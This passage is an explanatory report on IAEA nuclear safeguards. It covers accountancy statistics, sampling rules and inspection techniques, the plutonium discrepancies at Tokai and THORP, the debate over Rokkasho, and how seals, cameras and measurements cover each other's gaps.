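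Bonner and colleagues simulated 12 monthly balances with 13 kinds of test, most of them set to give a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year. In one case, where systematic errors made the results of different months rise and fall together, a combined Page's test detected a sudden loss of three monthly standard errors 52–79% of the time, depending on the month. It detected a slightly larger loss spread evenly over the year only 10% of the time. Even a test designed with advance knowledge of how the material would be taken had only a 15% chance of detecting this gradual loss.

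Detection was much better when most of the error came from measuring a large stock. Errors in neighbouring months then largely cancelled out, and the combined test detected the slow loss 74% of the time. Monthly accountancy can therefore detect slow losses if the shared flow errors are small. No test was best against every pattern of loss, and *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise treats the most sensitive and the fastest detection as goals that a plant cannot achieve together.

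These probabilities also assume that the plant's operator knows the size of its errors. When Bonner and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of those errors, the calculated chance of detecting one four-month loss ranged from 11% to 92% with a simple cumulative total and from 34% to 100% with a single Page's test on the monthly MUF figures. With the combined Page's tests, it stayed at 96% or higher.

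The IAEA's guide to reprocessing plants recommends that operators who face large absolute errors consider alternatives before adding more measurements. These include letting the agency monitor the process, accepting unannounced inspections, and submitting "mailbox" declarations, which the operator makes before knowing whether inspectors will come to check them.

### How many items inspectors need to test

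At an item facility, inspectors count the items and test a random sample, so they don't have to distinguish a small loss from the errors accumulated over a year's throughput. The sample size depends partly on how many items a diverter would have to falsify.

Suppose a store contains N items, of which d are falsified, and inspectors test n of them. Any particular falsified item escapes testing with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is approximately (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. If β is the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are willing to accept, setting the two equal and solving for n gives the IAEA's sampling rule:

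n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

Inspectors round the result up. To find d, they divide the amount they want to be able to detect by the average amount per item, and round that up too.

In a store of 400 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a diverter would have to empty four cans to obtain 8 kg, so d is 4. For a 90% detection probability, β is 0.1, and the rule gives 400 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/4</sup>) = 175.1, so inspectors test 176 cans. They need 64 cans for a 50% probability and 22 for 20%. The IAEA uses these three probabilities as its standard high, medium and low levels when it sets sample sizes.

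A larger store needs a larger sample, because four empty cans are harder to find among more full ones. With 800 cans, inspectors would need to test 351 for the same 90% probability. The rule uses only the number of items, so it also applies to other countable objects, including AI chips.

Inspectors have to test more items when each one contains a large share of a significant quantity. Lyman puts one significant quantity at about two spent-fuel assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, so someone diverting that much would need to replace only two assemblies (d = 2). In a pond of 500, inspectors would have to test 342 for a 90% chance of detecting at least one replaced assembly. They can avoid much of this testing if seals or cameras have maintained continuity of knowledge.

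The rule also assumes that the test never misses a falsified item. If an instrument misses an empty can 20% of the time, testing 176 of the 400 cans gives a detection probability of about 82% instead of 90%. Inspectors have to allow for such misses when they choose their instruments and sample sizes.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

A diverter does not have to empty whole cans. Taking a little from each of many cans yields the same amount of plutonium, and makes each falsified can harder to recognise. Besides gross defects, such as an empty container in place of a full one, the IAEA therefore distinguishes two smaller kinds:

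- A partial defect is an item missing a substantial part of its material, for example a fuel assembly from which someone has removed some of the rods.
- A bias defect is an item missing only a small fraction of its material.

Inspectors look for gross defects by counting items and taking quick radiation readings. For partial defects they weigh items and measure their radiation more carefully, with a typical uncertainty of 1–10%. For bias defects they usually take samples for laboratory analysis. Weighing could fail to reveal a bias defect if a diverter replaced the missing plutonium oxide with a harmless powder of the same weight, but the analysis would show a lower concentration of plutonium.

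The table applies the sampling rule to three ways of taking 8 kg from the same 400 cans, with a 90% chance of sampling at least one falsified can.

| How the diverter takes 8 kg | Falsified cans | Cans to test | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from each can | 4 | 176 | Quick radiation reading |
| Half of each can | 8 | 101 | Weighing and careful radiation measurement |
| 5% of each can | 80 | 12 | Laboratory analysis |

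When a diverter takes less from each can, inspectors need more precise tests, but fewer of them, because more cans are falsified. Inspectors do not know in advance which method a diverter has used, so they can combine the tests in a "nested" sample. Of the 176 cans, they would analyze 12 in a laboratory, weigh another 89 and carefully measure their radiation, and take a quick reading of the remaining 75. This works because the more precise tests also detect the larger defects.

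A nested sample works less well in a process stream, because the diverter can take a tiny share of everything that passes. At the 8,000 kg plant, removing 20 g from each of 400 batches of 20 kg would yield one significant quantity in a year. Each batch would be short by only 0.1%, which is at or below the uncertainty of a typical laboratory analysis.

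## What happened when large plants could not balance their books?

Between 1994 and 2005, the operators of three plants had to explain where large amounts of plutonium had gone: about 70 kg at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, 206 kg at a reprocessing plant in the same village, and 160 kg at THORP, a reprocessing plant in Britain. Officials reported no diversion at any of them. But the explanations took a long time, and critics used the cases to argue that safeguards cannot work at such plants.

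### Powder in the glove boxes

The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), a Japanese state-funded company, opened its Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in 1988. The plant made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, for two experimental reactors. Staff handled the powder in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Some of the powder stuck to the machinery or settled in cracks and corners, and stayed there when staff emptied the line for a physical inventory. Specialists call this residue holdup.

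PNC had expected to need special instruments. Its paper *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility* describes how it worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States from 1986 on automated measurements that do not require opening the equipment. According to Lyman, the operator noticed unusually heavy holdup soon after the plant started, and built a system with Los Alamos to measure it inside the glove boxes. That system had an uncertainty of about 15%, which is more than 10 kg on 70 kg of plutonium. So even if all the missing material was holdup, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity (8 kg). The agency wanted PNC to cut the glove boxes open, take the powder out and analyse it, but PNC refused.

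The dispute became public in May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington, disclosed the gap. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reports that the institute also asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. On 10 May, Japanese officials confirmed that 70 kg had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A PNC spokesman said the company had never expected so much to stay in the production line.

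PNC then shut the plant, recovered the powder, and installed new glove boxes and better instruments, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The missing material had mostly been in a place where nobody could measure it well. The operator's own observations and the growing MUF were the first signs of the problem, but the instrument that should have resolved the discrepancy was too inaccurate. Cameras could not have resolved it either, because they cannot show how much powder is stuck inside a machine. The final figure leaves some doubt, because a remainder just under 10 kg can still exceed a significant quantity.

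### Plutonium that bypassed the measuring tank

On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry told the country's Atomic Energy Commission that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes in that time, so the gap was about 3%. It was a shipper/receiver difference between the reactor operators' calculations and the plant's own measurements.

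On 1 April the ministry cut the figure to 59 kg. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the ministry's report on accounting at the plant, breaks down the other 147 kg:

- 106 kg had gone into the tanks for high-level liquid waste without passing through the input tank, where the plant takes its first accurate measurement. The plant filtered the dissolved fuel, and the water used to wash the filters carried undissolved particles to the waste tanks by a separate route.
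- 29 kg had decayed before the plant measured it. The plant had allowed for this decay only since 1994.
- 12 kg was still attached to the hulls, the chopped-up metal tubes that had held the fuel.

The ministry judged that errors in the measurements and the reactor calculations could explain the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of all the plutonium processed. The IAEA confirmed the corrected figures.

Most of the gap was therefore material in an unmeasured place, and the rest was decay and probable error. The comparison with the reactors' figures revealed a difference but not its cause, and measurements at the input tank could not include plutonium that never reached it. The IAEA's sampling of the waste showed that the operator's declarations were wrong. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan agreed on random sampling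 in 1996, and the agency reported the differences to Japan in 1998. The operator improved its analysis while the plant was shut from 1997 to 2000. The accounts were corrected five years after the IAEA's finding, a delay the ministry conceded was too long.

Lyman questions how Japan could give such exact figures for the plutonium in hulls and liquid waste, where it is hard to measure. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a review by two safeguards specialists for the US government, lends some support to this doubt. Analysts estimate the plutonium in hulls by counting neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and assuming that the ratio of plutonium to curium is the same in the hulls as in the dissolved fuel. Specialists still disagree about whether it is. However, the hulls account for only 12 of the 147 kg.

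The explanation for the 106 kg is physically plausible, because a small German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, had a similar problem. The IAEA learned there that the operator filtered samples before analysing them, so nobody measured the plutonium in undissolved particles. The precedent makes the long delay at Tokai harder to excuse.

As a result, the operator and Los Alamos developed an instrument to measure the hulls. The IAEA also found that the reactor calculations had a different bias for each reactor type, and began comparing the plant's measurements with data from the fuel's manufacturer instead. Japan also published details relevant to MUF for the first time, in its 2004 plutonium figures, according to *Data*, from the Japanese nuclear information group CNIC.

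### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England actually lost plutonium from its process, although it never left the building. A pipe that fed one of the plant's accountancy tanks began to leak slightly before 28 August 2004 and broke completely around 15 January 2005. By the time staff found the leak, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had run onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

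Euratom, not the IAEA, applied the safeguards at THORP, and it used the same one-month timeliness goal for plutonium. It had access to the operator's accounts and apparently ran its own statistical tests on process data. Lyman found no indication that Euratom's inspectors noticed the leak before the operator did.

Accountancy provided the first sign that led to action. In March 2005 the operator's safeguards department saw that the plant was measuring less material than the reactors' figures predicted. Instruments in the cell had already recorded rapid rises in temperature and in the level of liquid in the sump, a drain in the cell floor, but staff had neither acted on these readings nor followed the procedures for sampling the sump. The plant's safety case, the document that justified running it, assumed that staff would detect and recover a leak within days, as Human Factors 101's *THORP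 (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* notes. More than a month passed between the first clear warning and the shutdown on 18 April. Managers sent a camera into the cell because of discrepancies in the material balance and signs of liquid in the sump, according to the US Department of Energy, and on 20 April it showed the severed pipe.

The operator had pumped the liquid back into tanks by 14 June. It later paid a fine of £500,000, and the regulator's report listed 55 recommendations and actions. The operator's own inquiry called for a system that would track nuclear material closely enough to reveal a leak promptly. It said the existing accounts were meant to provide overall balances, not to follow material in real time. Lyman finds this baffling, because the operator and Euratom had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at THORP.

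It's unclear how much we can learn about diversion from a leak. The leak should have been easier to detect in one respect, since nobody was falsifying records to hide it, yet it went unnoticed for months. But a diverter would also have had to get highly radioactive liquid out of a sealed cell and off the site, and the leak did not test the seals, cameras and radiation detectors that might have caught them.

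### Miller's argument

In 1990, before any of these cases became public, the Nuclear Control Institute published Marvin Miller's paper *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* Miller concluded that safeguards at large plutonium plants could not meet the IAEA's own goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity.

As Lyman recounts it, Miller first argued that the detection goals are a fair test of whether safeguards work. Meeting them matters for the credibility of the international system and pushes states to keep national accounts strict enough to deter theft by a plant's own staff. At the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, however, the smallest loss that measurements could detect was 246 kg, about 30 times the goal. Instruments also could not accurately measure the plutonium in hulls and other waste, which would make the unexplained total grow over time.

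Miller named three improvements that could change this conclusion. Lyman checked on them 15 years later and found little progress:

- **Smaller errors in the process area.** The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001.
- **Weekly balances.** Lyman thought the THORP leak cast doubt on whether near-real-time accountancy could yet deliver these.
- **Better waste measurements.** New neutron counters worked well on pure material but much less well on dirty or mixed material. Press reports put the scrap from decades of fuel work at Tokai at 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, and measurements of the contaminated part had errors of 10–50%. At best, that is an uncertainty of 15 kg on 150 kg.

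The Tokai cases support Miller on waste and holdup, but they also point to a problem the calculation leaves out. The follow-up failed, since both gaps were many times larger than a significant quantity and people knew about them for years. A more sensitive balance would have revealed the gaps sooner, but it would not have made PNC open its glove boxes.

### What practitioners reply

The people who design safeguards for such plants mostly accept Miller's arithmetic. Ehinger and Johnson write that specialists always knew verification measurements were too insensitive to detect the loss of a significant quantity at a commercial-scale plant. They reply that the IAEA should supplement the annual balance by closing balances more often, monitoring the process continuously, using C/S, and checking that the plant is built as the operator declared. Together these measures are meant to show that the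 plant is operating as declared.

Experience at smaller plants gives this some support. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings from chart recorders on 25 tanks and used them several times to resolve discrepancies or confirm the operator's statements. The data came from the operator's own instruments, but faking one transfer would have required falsifying several charts consistently. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Ehinger and Johnson call the data from tanks in the main process "invaluable". The IAEA had studied near-real-time accountancy there since 1978 but did not introduce it until 1991. It found that the operator lacked reliable figures for its measurement errors.

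Tokai also showed how hard it is to add safeguards to a finished plant. An improvement plan begun in 1987 listed 28 needs and revealed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough. At Rokkasho, the agency had a chance to start work on safeguards earlier.

### The approach built for Rokkasho

Japan designed the Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about eight times as much as Tokai. The IAEA began preparing in 1987. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met in a forum called LASCAR to work out whether effective safeguards were possible at that scale. The resulting safeguards system had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. The table shows some of this equipment, with weaknesses that follow from how it works.

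| Part of the plant | What the inspectors use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spent-fuel ponds | 12 cameras above the ponds, 6 under water, and radiation detectors in the unloading canals | The detectors look only for gross defects |
| Hulls | Neutron counters | The result is approximate and depends on the disputed curium ratio |
| Main process tanks | Independent pressure instruments on 12 tanks, and signals from the operator's instruments on 80 more | Most of the sensors belong to the operator |
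| MOX powder line | 142 neutron detectors on the glove boxes | The calculation needs data on the solution that feeds the line |
| MOX product store | Cameras, neutron detectors and a seal | They show movement, not quantity |

Design verification produced the clearest success. During commissioning, before any plutonium was in the plant, the IAEA found a flaw in the input tank. Thin tubes in the tank blow bubbles into the liquid, and the pressure needed shows how much liquid there is. The builders had put sheaths around the tubes to steady them, but air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, at considerable cost. An annual balance might never have revealed this error, because it would have affected every batch in much the same way.

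Process monitoring should work best against a leak like the one at THORP. The independent instruments measured the volume in a tank to within 0.05% during commissioning, and software compares the volume that leaves one tank with the volume that arrives in the next. The liquid that leaked at THORP contained one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) per 4,000 litres or so. An error of 0.05% on a full 23-cubic-metre tank, the size of the one at THORP, is about 12 litres. The comparison is less useful later in the process, where the solution is more concentrated and 8 kg occupies a much smaller volume. It also cannot detect a swap for a liquid of the same density, so inspectors still need samples.

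Inspectors could not take enough samples for a monthly check because the plant's automatic system, which sends small bottles through pneumatic tubes, cannot sample many tanks at once. They planned smaller checks about every ten days instead. For the 8,000 kg plant used as an example earlier, with the same 3 kg error in each stock measurement, a ten-day balance would reliably detect a sudden loss of about 16 kg. That is far better than 264 kg, but it is still two significant quantities, and a slow loss would be harder to find.

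The limited independence of the evidence is a more serious weakness. To save money and space, LASCAR had recommended that the IAEA share equipment with the Japanese inspectorate and preferably use the operator's own. Most of the systems had few built-in protections against tampering, and adding them later was expensive. For one waste-measuring system, the IAEA gave up on sharing because it could not justify the cost. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that each party should have its own instruments wherever possible.

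Lyman's related objection is that safeguards matter most when a state does not want to cooperate, yet the team that developed the approach called open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important reason for its success. He also notes that he had seen no report claiming the detection goals could be met at Rokkasho. Four years later, Ehinger and Johnson described the extra measures as providing "added assurance", which is not the same as a detection probability.

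Miller therefore seems right that accountancy alone cannot meet the goal, though other measures do seem to block many of the ways to exploit that weakness, as the practitioners argue. It is still unknown whether the combination detects the loss of 8 kg with high probability. That depends on which route a diverter would choose and how well inspectors follow up on alarms, so counting the equipment cannot settle it.

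### A plant that has never run at full scale

The approach has not yet been tested at the throughput Rokkasho was designed for. *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki, 2023) reports that construction began in 1993, with completion due in 1997, and that tests with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008 revealed technical problems. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has postponed completion 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, but the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant stands, has said it "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The company's progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), states that it finished explaining its design to the nuclear regulator in June 2026 and expected to need another three to four months to prepare an amended application.

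The delay makes some of the earlier verification harder to rely on. Inspectors calibrated important tanks with equipment set up inside cells that have since been closed. Future checks will require adding liquid from outside, through pipes that the original calibration may not have used. The laser scanner that recorded the layout of the cells also had to be modified before anyone could take it back into contaminated areas.

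Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's provisional operating plan, *六ヶ所再処理施設およびＭＯＸ燃料加工施設 暫定操業計画*, projects no reprocessing in fiscal 2026 (to March 2027), 70 tonnes of fuel in fiscal 2027, yielding 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, and 400 tonnes in fiscal 2030, yielding 3.2 tonnes. With a 1% error, the smallest loss an annual balance could reliably detect would be about 20 kg in fiscal 2027 and about 106 kg in fiscal 2030, when the plant would be running at only half its design capacity.

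## What do seals and cameras add, and how does each measure cover another's gaps?

Accountancy covers only the material that passes a measuring point. At Tokai, 106 kg of plutonium reached the waste tanks without passing through the input tank and was missing from the plant's books for years. Containment and surveillance (C/S) covers part of this gap, because seals, cameras and other sensors can show whether anything left a store or a plant by another route. They usually can't show how much left, so inspectors still need measurements to follow up on what the devices record. Both methods also depend on someone checking that the measuring points, seals and cameras are in the right places.

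### How a seal shows that someone opened a container

An IAEA seal is meant to show inspectors whether a container has been opened. It provides no physical protection, so an operator who needs to get into the container can break the seal.

Nuclear Engineering International describes three parts of a sealing system: the seal, the enclosure and the attachment. The enclosure, for example a steel container with a lid, surrounds the material. The attachment, usually a wire or a fibre-optic cable, joins the lid to the container so that nobody can open it without disturbing the seal. Inspectors have to examine all three parts, because an intact seal doesn't show that the container's walls are intact. For some containers, they use a laser scanner to map small cracks, pits and dents in the surface, then compare the map with an earlier one.

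Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors use each one only once. The metal cap seal described earlier is the most widely used. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) puts the number checked in Vienna at about 20,000 a year.

Inspectors can check some other passive seals on the spot. One kind holds the ends of a cable made of many plastic fibres, which form a random pattern when the inspector closes the seal. The inspector uses a reader to light up the fibres and photograph the pattern, and a later photograph has to match. For containers under water, the IAEA uses a bolt containing randomly arranged metal discs. An inspector sends ultrasonic pulses into the bolt and compares the echoes with those recorded at installation. Removing the bolt breaks part of it, but the echoes still identify it afterwards.

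Active seals are reusable and contain a battery and electronics. The IAEA's Electronic Optical Sealing System sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the seal records when and for how long, so inspectors have a shorter period to investigate. Suppose they seal a store on 1 March and return on 1 June to find that someone has opened it. With a passive seal, they would have to account for all three months. An active seal might show a single opening from 10:05 to 10:40 on 14 April, which they could compare with the operator's log and the camera recordings.

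Passive seals are still useful because they are simpler and cheaper. Ultrasonic bolts can last for decades, while the electronic seal's main batteries last about two years.

### What cameras and radiation monitors record

Cameras work best where little happens. In a spent-fuel pond, few activities look like the removal of fuel, so inspectors can examine each one. Two or more cameras typically cover the whole area, and the IAEA sets the interval between pictures so that at least two pictures would show any item being moved, which lets inspectors tell which way it went. If the fastest possible removal took 20 minutes, for example, a picture every ten minutes would be enough, or 12,960 pictures in 90 days.

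Cameras also need light, and a dark picture proves nothing. The IAEA therefore developed battery-powered lamps as a backup for a plant's own lighting.

A camera can show a container leaving a pond, but not what is inside. Radiation monitors help because nuclear material emits gamma rays, neutrons or both. Measuring this radiation lets inspectors distinguish fresh fuel from spent fuel, and both from objects that are not fuel. Two detectors placed along a route also show the direction of travel. The signal falls with the square of the distance, so a detector two metres from the fuel receives a quarter of what it would at one metre. A closer detector receives a stronger signal but is more likely to get in the way or be damaged.

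Operators refuel Canadian-designed CANDU reactors while the reactors are running, so inspectors cannot seal the core between refuellings as they do at a light-water reactor. Instead, a monitor near the core detects each discharge of irradiated fuel. A counter then records the number of fuel bundles on their way to the storage bay, even when two pass together, so in this case the surveillance equipment does produce a quantity. Other detectors cover access ports that fuel should never use. Inspectors compare the results with the operator's declarations.

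A radiation monitor or an electronic seal can also trigger a camera as soon as it detects an event, and time stamps let inspectors match the records. The seal records when it was opened, the camera shows who or what was there, and a radiation monitor at the door can show whether nuclear material went through.

### Trusting a device in someone else's building

Seals and cameras spend months in a plant that the inspected party owns. They can be defeated, so the IAEA tests their designs for weaknesses and looks for signs of tampering during use.

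The agency first checks whether a new device works as designed, then whether its results are good enough to support a safeguards conclusion. The second check includes a vulnerability assessment, in which the agency, outside experts or both evaluate the equipment's security. For sealing systems and unattended monitors, an independent body does the assessment. Before installing an unattended monitoring system, staff also run it in Vienna with simulated signals for at least 90 days to find faulty parts. Ninety days was the typical time between inspectors' visits in 2011.

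Authentication measures assure the IAEA that the data from an installed device are genuine. For digital data, the device typically uses a secret key to calculate a code from each picture or reading. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data that may be commercially sensitive. The electronic seal erases its keys if it detects that someone has opened its housing, so it can't go on producing data that look valid. If someone has compromised a device's security-critical parts, the IAEA does not draw conclusions from that device, even if its readings look normal.

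Authentication only shows that the data came from a particular device and that nobody altered them. Inspectors still have to check that the device was in the right place and working.

State-of-health reports help with the last point. They describe the equipment's condition, such as its power supply, and can include signs of malfunction or tampering. Suppose a camera at a spent-fuel pond fails the day after a quarterly visit. Without remote reports, inspectors discover this about 90 days later, when the three-month timeliness goal has already passed. If the camera reports every night, staff in Vienna can find out the next day and send someone to repair it. The reports do not recover the lost pictures, but they keep the gap short. By 2010 the agency had connected 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitoring systems for remote reporting. All of this depends on the state leaving the equipment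 running, and the loss of monitoring in Iran in 2025 shows that a state may not.

### What seals and cameras do for the books

Suppose a reprocessing plant secretly receives ten spent-fuel assemblies, extracts their plutonium and ships it out. At about two assemblies per significant quantity, that is about five significant quantities. None of it appears in the opening stock, the recorded inflows and outflows or the closing stock, so material unaccounted for (MUF) does not change. Accountancy alone cannot detect this, however accurate the measurements, because the operator never presented the material for measurement.

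C/S can detect it by covering the routes in and out. Paragraph 46(b)(ii) of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, directs the IAEA to take advantage of C/S when drawing material balance areas, to help ensure that flow measurements are complete. If a building has five openings large enough for a fuel assembly, the agency can seal four of them and measure what passes through the fifth. It then needs only one measuring station, and the intact seals are evidence that nothing went around it.

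Seals also help prevent material from being counted twice during an inventory. Suppose two rooms should each hold 50 cans of plutonium oxide, but four cans are missing from the second. If inspectors count the first room today and the second tomorrow, someone could move four cans overnight and both counts would come to 50. Sealing the first room after the count would prevent this, or at least reveal it. Inspectors can also seal material they have not yet measured, which the IAEA calls "freezing" it, so that it stays as it was until they have time to measure it.

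Seals and cameras save the most work by avoiding repeat measurements. In the earlier example of a 500-assembly pond, inspectors had to test 342 assemblies for a 90% chance of finding at least one of two dummies. Doing this every three months would take 1,368 tests a year. If seals and cameras have maintained continuity of knowledge since the last full check, inspectors can run the tests once a year and use the other three visits mainly to review the evidence from the devices.

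These benefits are smaller in a bulk plant. A fuel assembly can be more than three metres long, so it cannot fit through a narrow or bent ventilation duct and is hard for a camera to miss. But eight kilograms of plutonium in powder takes up only a few litres, and a diverter can remove it in smaller amounts. C/S matters more at large bulk plants because accountancy is so weak there, but it is also harder to do well, so both methods can miss some of the same diversions.

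### What measurements do for a broken seal

A broken seal or a dark camera is an anomaly, and the IAEA states that an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Staff may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, and the agency should then be notified by the fastest means available, unless another arrangement applies.

Inspectors cannot treat every such event as a diversion, but they cannot ignore it either. Accountancy lets them resolve it by measuring what is behind the seal. Without these measurements, C/S would produce a growing list of unexplained events, and a diverter might hope to hide a diversion among them.

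The result is only as good as the measurement. A count of cans, for example, cannot exclude partial or bias defects.

### Checking that both are looking at the right place

Seals and cameras would have been of little use at Tokai until someone understood the plant's pipework. The plutonium that bypassed the input tank never left the plant, so cameras at the doors had nothing to record. Tracing the pipework from the filters to the waste tanks might have revealed the route earlier.

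In design information verification, inspectors compare a plant with the drawings the state supplied. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel Management*, a guide for designers and operators, advises starting before construction. Inspectors can then check the ground for undeclared tunnels or rooms, which is much harder once concrete covers it. On later visits, they look for new openings, changed equipment and anything else that would make a seal or camera less effective. They can use a laser scanner to detect changes in pipe layout to within millimetres.

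Ordinary inspections add unpredictability that fixed devices lack, because the operator does not know in advance exactly what an inspector will look at. With short-notice random inspections, the operator does not know the day either. These inspections can be impractical at sites so remote that the journey takes longer than the notice period.

The table lists common ways to divert material, several of them from the IAEA's spent-fuel guide, and the measure most likely to reveal each. The last column gives that measure's main weakness and what can make up for it.

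| Diversion route | Measure most likely to reveal it | Its main gap, and what covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not record an incoming shipment | Comparison with the sender's report | The sender may not report it either; a radiation monitor at the entrance can register the arrival |
| Fuel leaves through an opening not meant for fuel | Seal, camera or radiation monitor on the opening | Nobody may know about the opening; design verification looks for it |
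| A dummy replaces a fuel assembly | Radiation measurement or Cerenkov viewing | Inspectors test only a sample; cameras record the movement of the real assembly |
| Someone removes rods from an assembly | Partial-defect test, such as a tomographic scan | Tests are slow; seals and cameras show whether anyone had access |
| Items move between rooms so that inspectors count them twice | Temporary seals during the inventory | Sealed rooms may disrupt work; item numbers and simultaneous counts also help |
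| The operator overstates the plutonium in waste | Measurement of the waste | Waste measurements are imprecise; inspectors can seal or monitor the waste and sample it later |
| A little material disappears from every batch | Laboratory analysis and tests of MUF over time | Measurement error can hide the loss; monitors at the exits may detect the material |
| The plant processes undeclared material | C/S on the entrances and exits, and process monitoring | Accountancy leaves it out; design verification and environmental samples can provide evidence |
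| A secret plant processes undeclared material elsewhere | None of the measures at declared plants | The IAEA needs wider access and other sources of information |

Inspectors usually collect environmental samples by wiping surfaces in and around a plant. Laboratories can find particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across on the wipes and work out what material people have handled there.

The last row shows the largest gap. However well the measures at a declared plant cover each other's gaps, they reveal very little about a plant the IAEA does not know exists.

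### A seal fails at a pond

Suppose the IAEA divides the 500-assembly pond into five areas of 100 assemblies each and puts a sealed cover over each area that the operator does not regularly use. At the next visit, inspectors find one seal broken. They have lost continuity of knowledge for that area unless other evidence covers the time since their last visit.

The inspectors first check the other evidence. If cameras covered the pond throughout and recorded nothing leaving, and a radiation monitor at the exit also detected nothing leaving, the inspectors may need to do little more about the broken seal. How much they can rely on this evidence depends on what the IAEA designed the other devices to detect. A camera set up to see large containers leaving the hall may not show in detail what someone did under a cover.

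If the evidence is incomplete, inspectors apply a new seal to prevent further changes, then verify the contents again. They count the assemblies, read any visible identification numbers and test a sample. With 100 assemblies, two of which could be dummies, the sampling rule gives 100 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/2</sup>) = 68.4, so they test 69 for the usual 90% detection probability. If a single seal had covered the whole pond, they would have had to test 342. Dividing a store into sections is therefore an inexpensive way to limit the testing needed after a failure, provided the agency plans it in advance.

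Inspectors also need a different type of test once they lose continuity of knowledge. In a routine check, they often use a Cerenkov viewer, which detects the glow of an assembly that has been in a reactor but does not measure its plutonium. They infer that the plutonium is present because continuity of knowledge shows that nobody has taken the assembly apart since it left the core. Without that continuity, the inference no longer holds, because the glow might look normal even if a few rods were missing.

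Inspectors may therefore need a fork detector, which measures the gamma rays and neutrons from an assembly to check how long and how intensively it was used in the reactor. The operator has to lift each assembly into the instrument. According to the IAEA guide, the uncertainty in measuring plutonium or uranium in spent fuel is about 10% or more in many cases, but one rod may hold 1% or less of an assembly's material. A good seal can therefore provide stronger evidence about a missing rod than a measurement of plutonium content can. Tomography can find a single missing rod, but checking many assemblies this way takes a lot of work.

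After a successful check, inspectors apply a new seal and continuity of knowledge starts again. They know what stock is there now, but they still don't know what happened during the gap. For spent fuel this is usually acceptable, because the main concern is whether the material is still there. It would be a bigger problem for computing, because a finished calculation leaves no stock to measure.

### When nobody can reopen the cask

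After spent fuel has cooled in a pond for some years, operators can move it into large shielded containers called dry casks. Suppose a cask holds 20 assemblies, or about ten significant quantities, and the operator welds it shut. Reopening it would mean cutting the weld and handling highly radioactive fuel with remote equipment, so inspectors cannot plan to do that every time a camera fails.

The IAEA therefore makes the main measurement before loading. It has no fixed standard of accuracy and uses the best method it has approved. If an assembly is easy to take apart, inspectors look for partial defects, such as missing rods. For some welded assemblies, the agency has accepted a check for gross defects only.

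Inspectors have to maintain continuity of knowledge from that point until the operator closes the cask. They can watch in person or use cameras, seals and radiation monitors. At some concrete silos for dry storage, for example, the agency lowers two gamma detectors to different depths in a tube beside the fuel. The detectors confirm that each container has gone down into the silo. When the silo is full, inspectors replace the detectors with seals and the operator welds the cover.

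Inspectors have to review the data before the canister is welded shut, which may take a few working days. If they find a gap in the data while the fuel is still accessible, they can measure the fuel again. To avoid delays, the IAEA has defined a near-real-time system that automatically compares the operator's declarations with the records of the safeguards equipment. If the two agree, the system notifies the operator that the next step, such as welding a canister, can go ahead.

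Once the cask is in storage, the agency applies dual C/S, with two independent measures on every plausible diversion route, such as a seal on the lid and a camera covering the storage hall. Inspectors can also attach a seal between the cask and a fixed object. If that seal stays intact, they know the cask has not moved and do not have to lift it to look underneath.

If both measures on a route fail, inspectors may still have a radiation fingerprint of the fuel, recorded by pulling a detector up a tube alongside it and measuring how the radiation varies with height. If a later scan shows the same pattern, after correction for radioactive decay, this indicates that the fuel is still present and undisturbed, although the scan does not measure the plutonium. This fallback exists only if the cask has a suitable tube and someone took the first scan while continuity of knowledge was intact.

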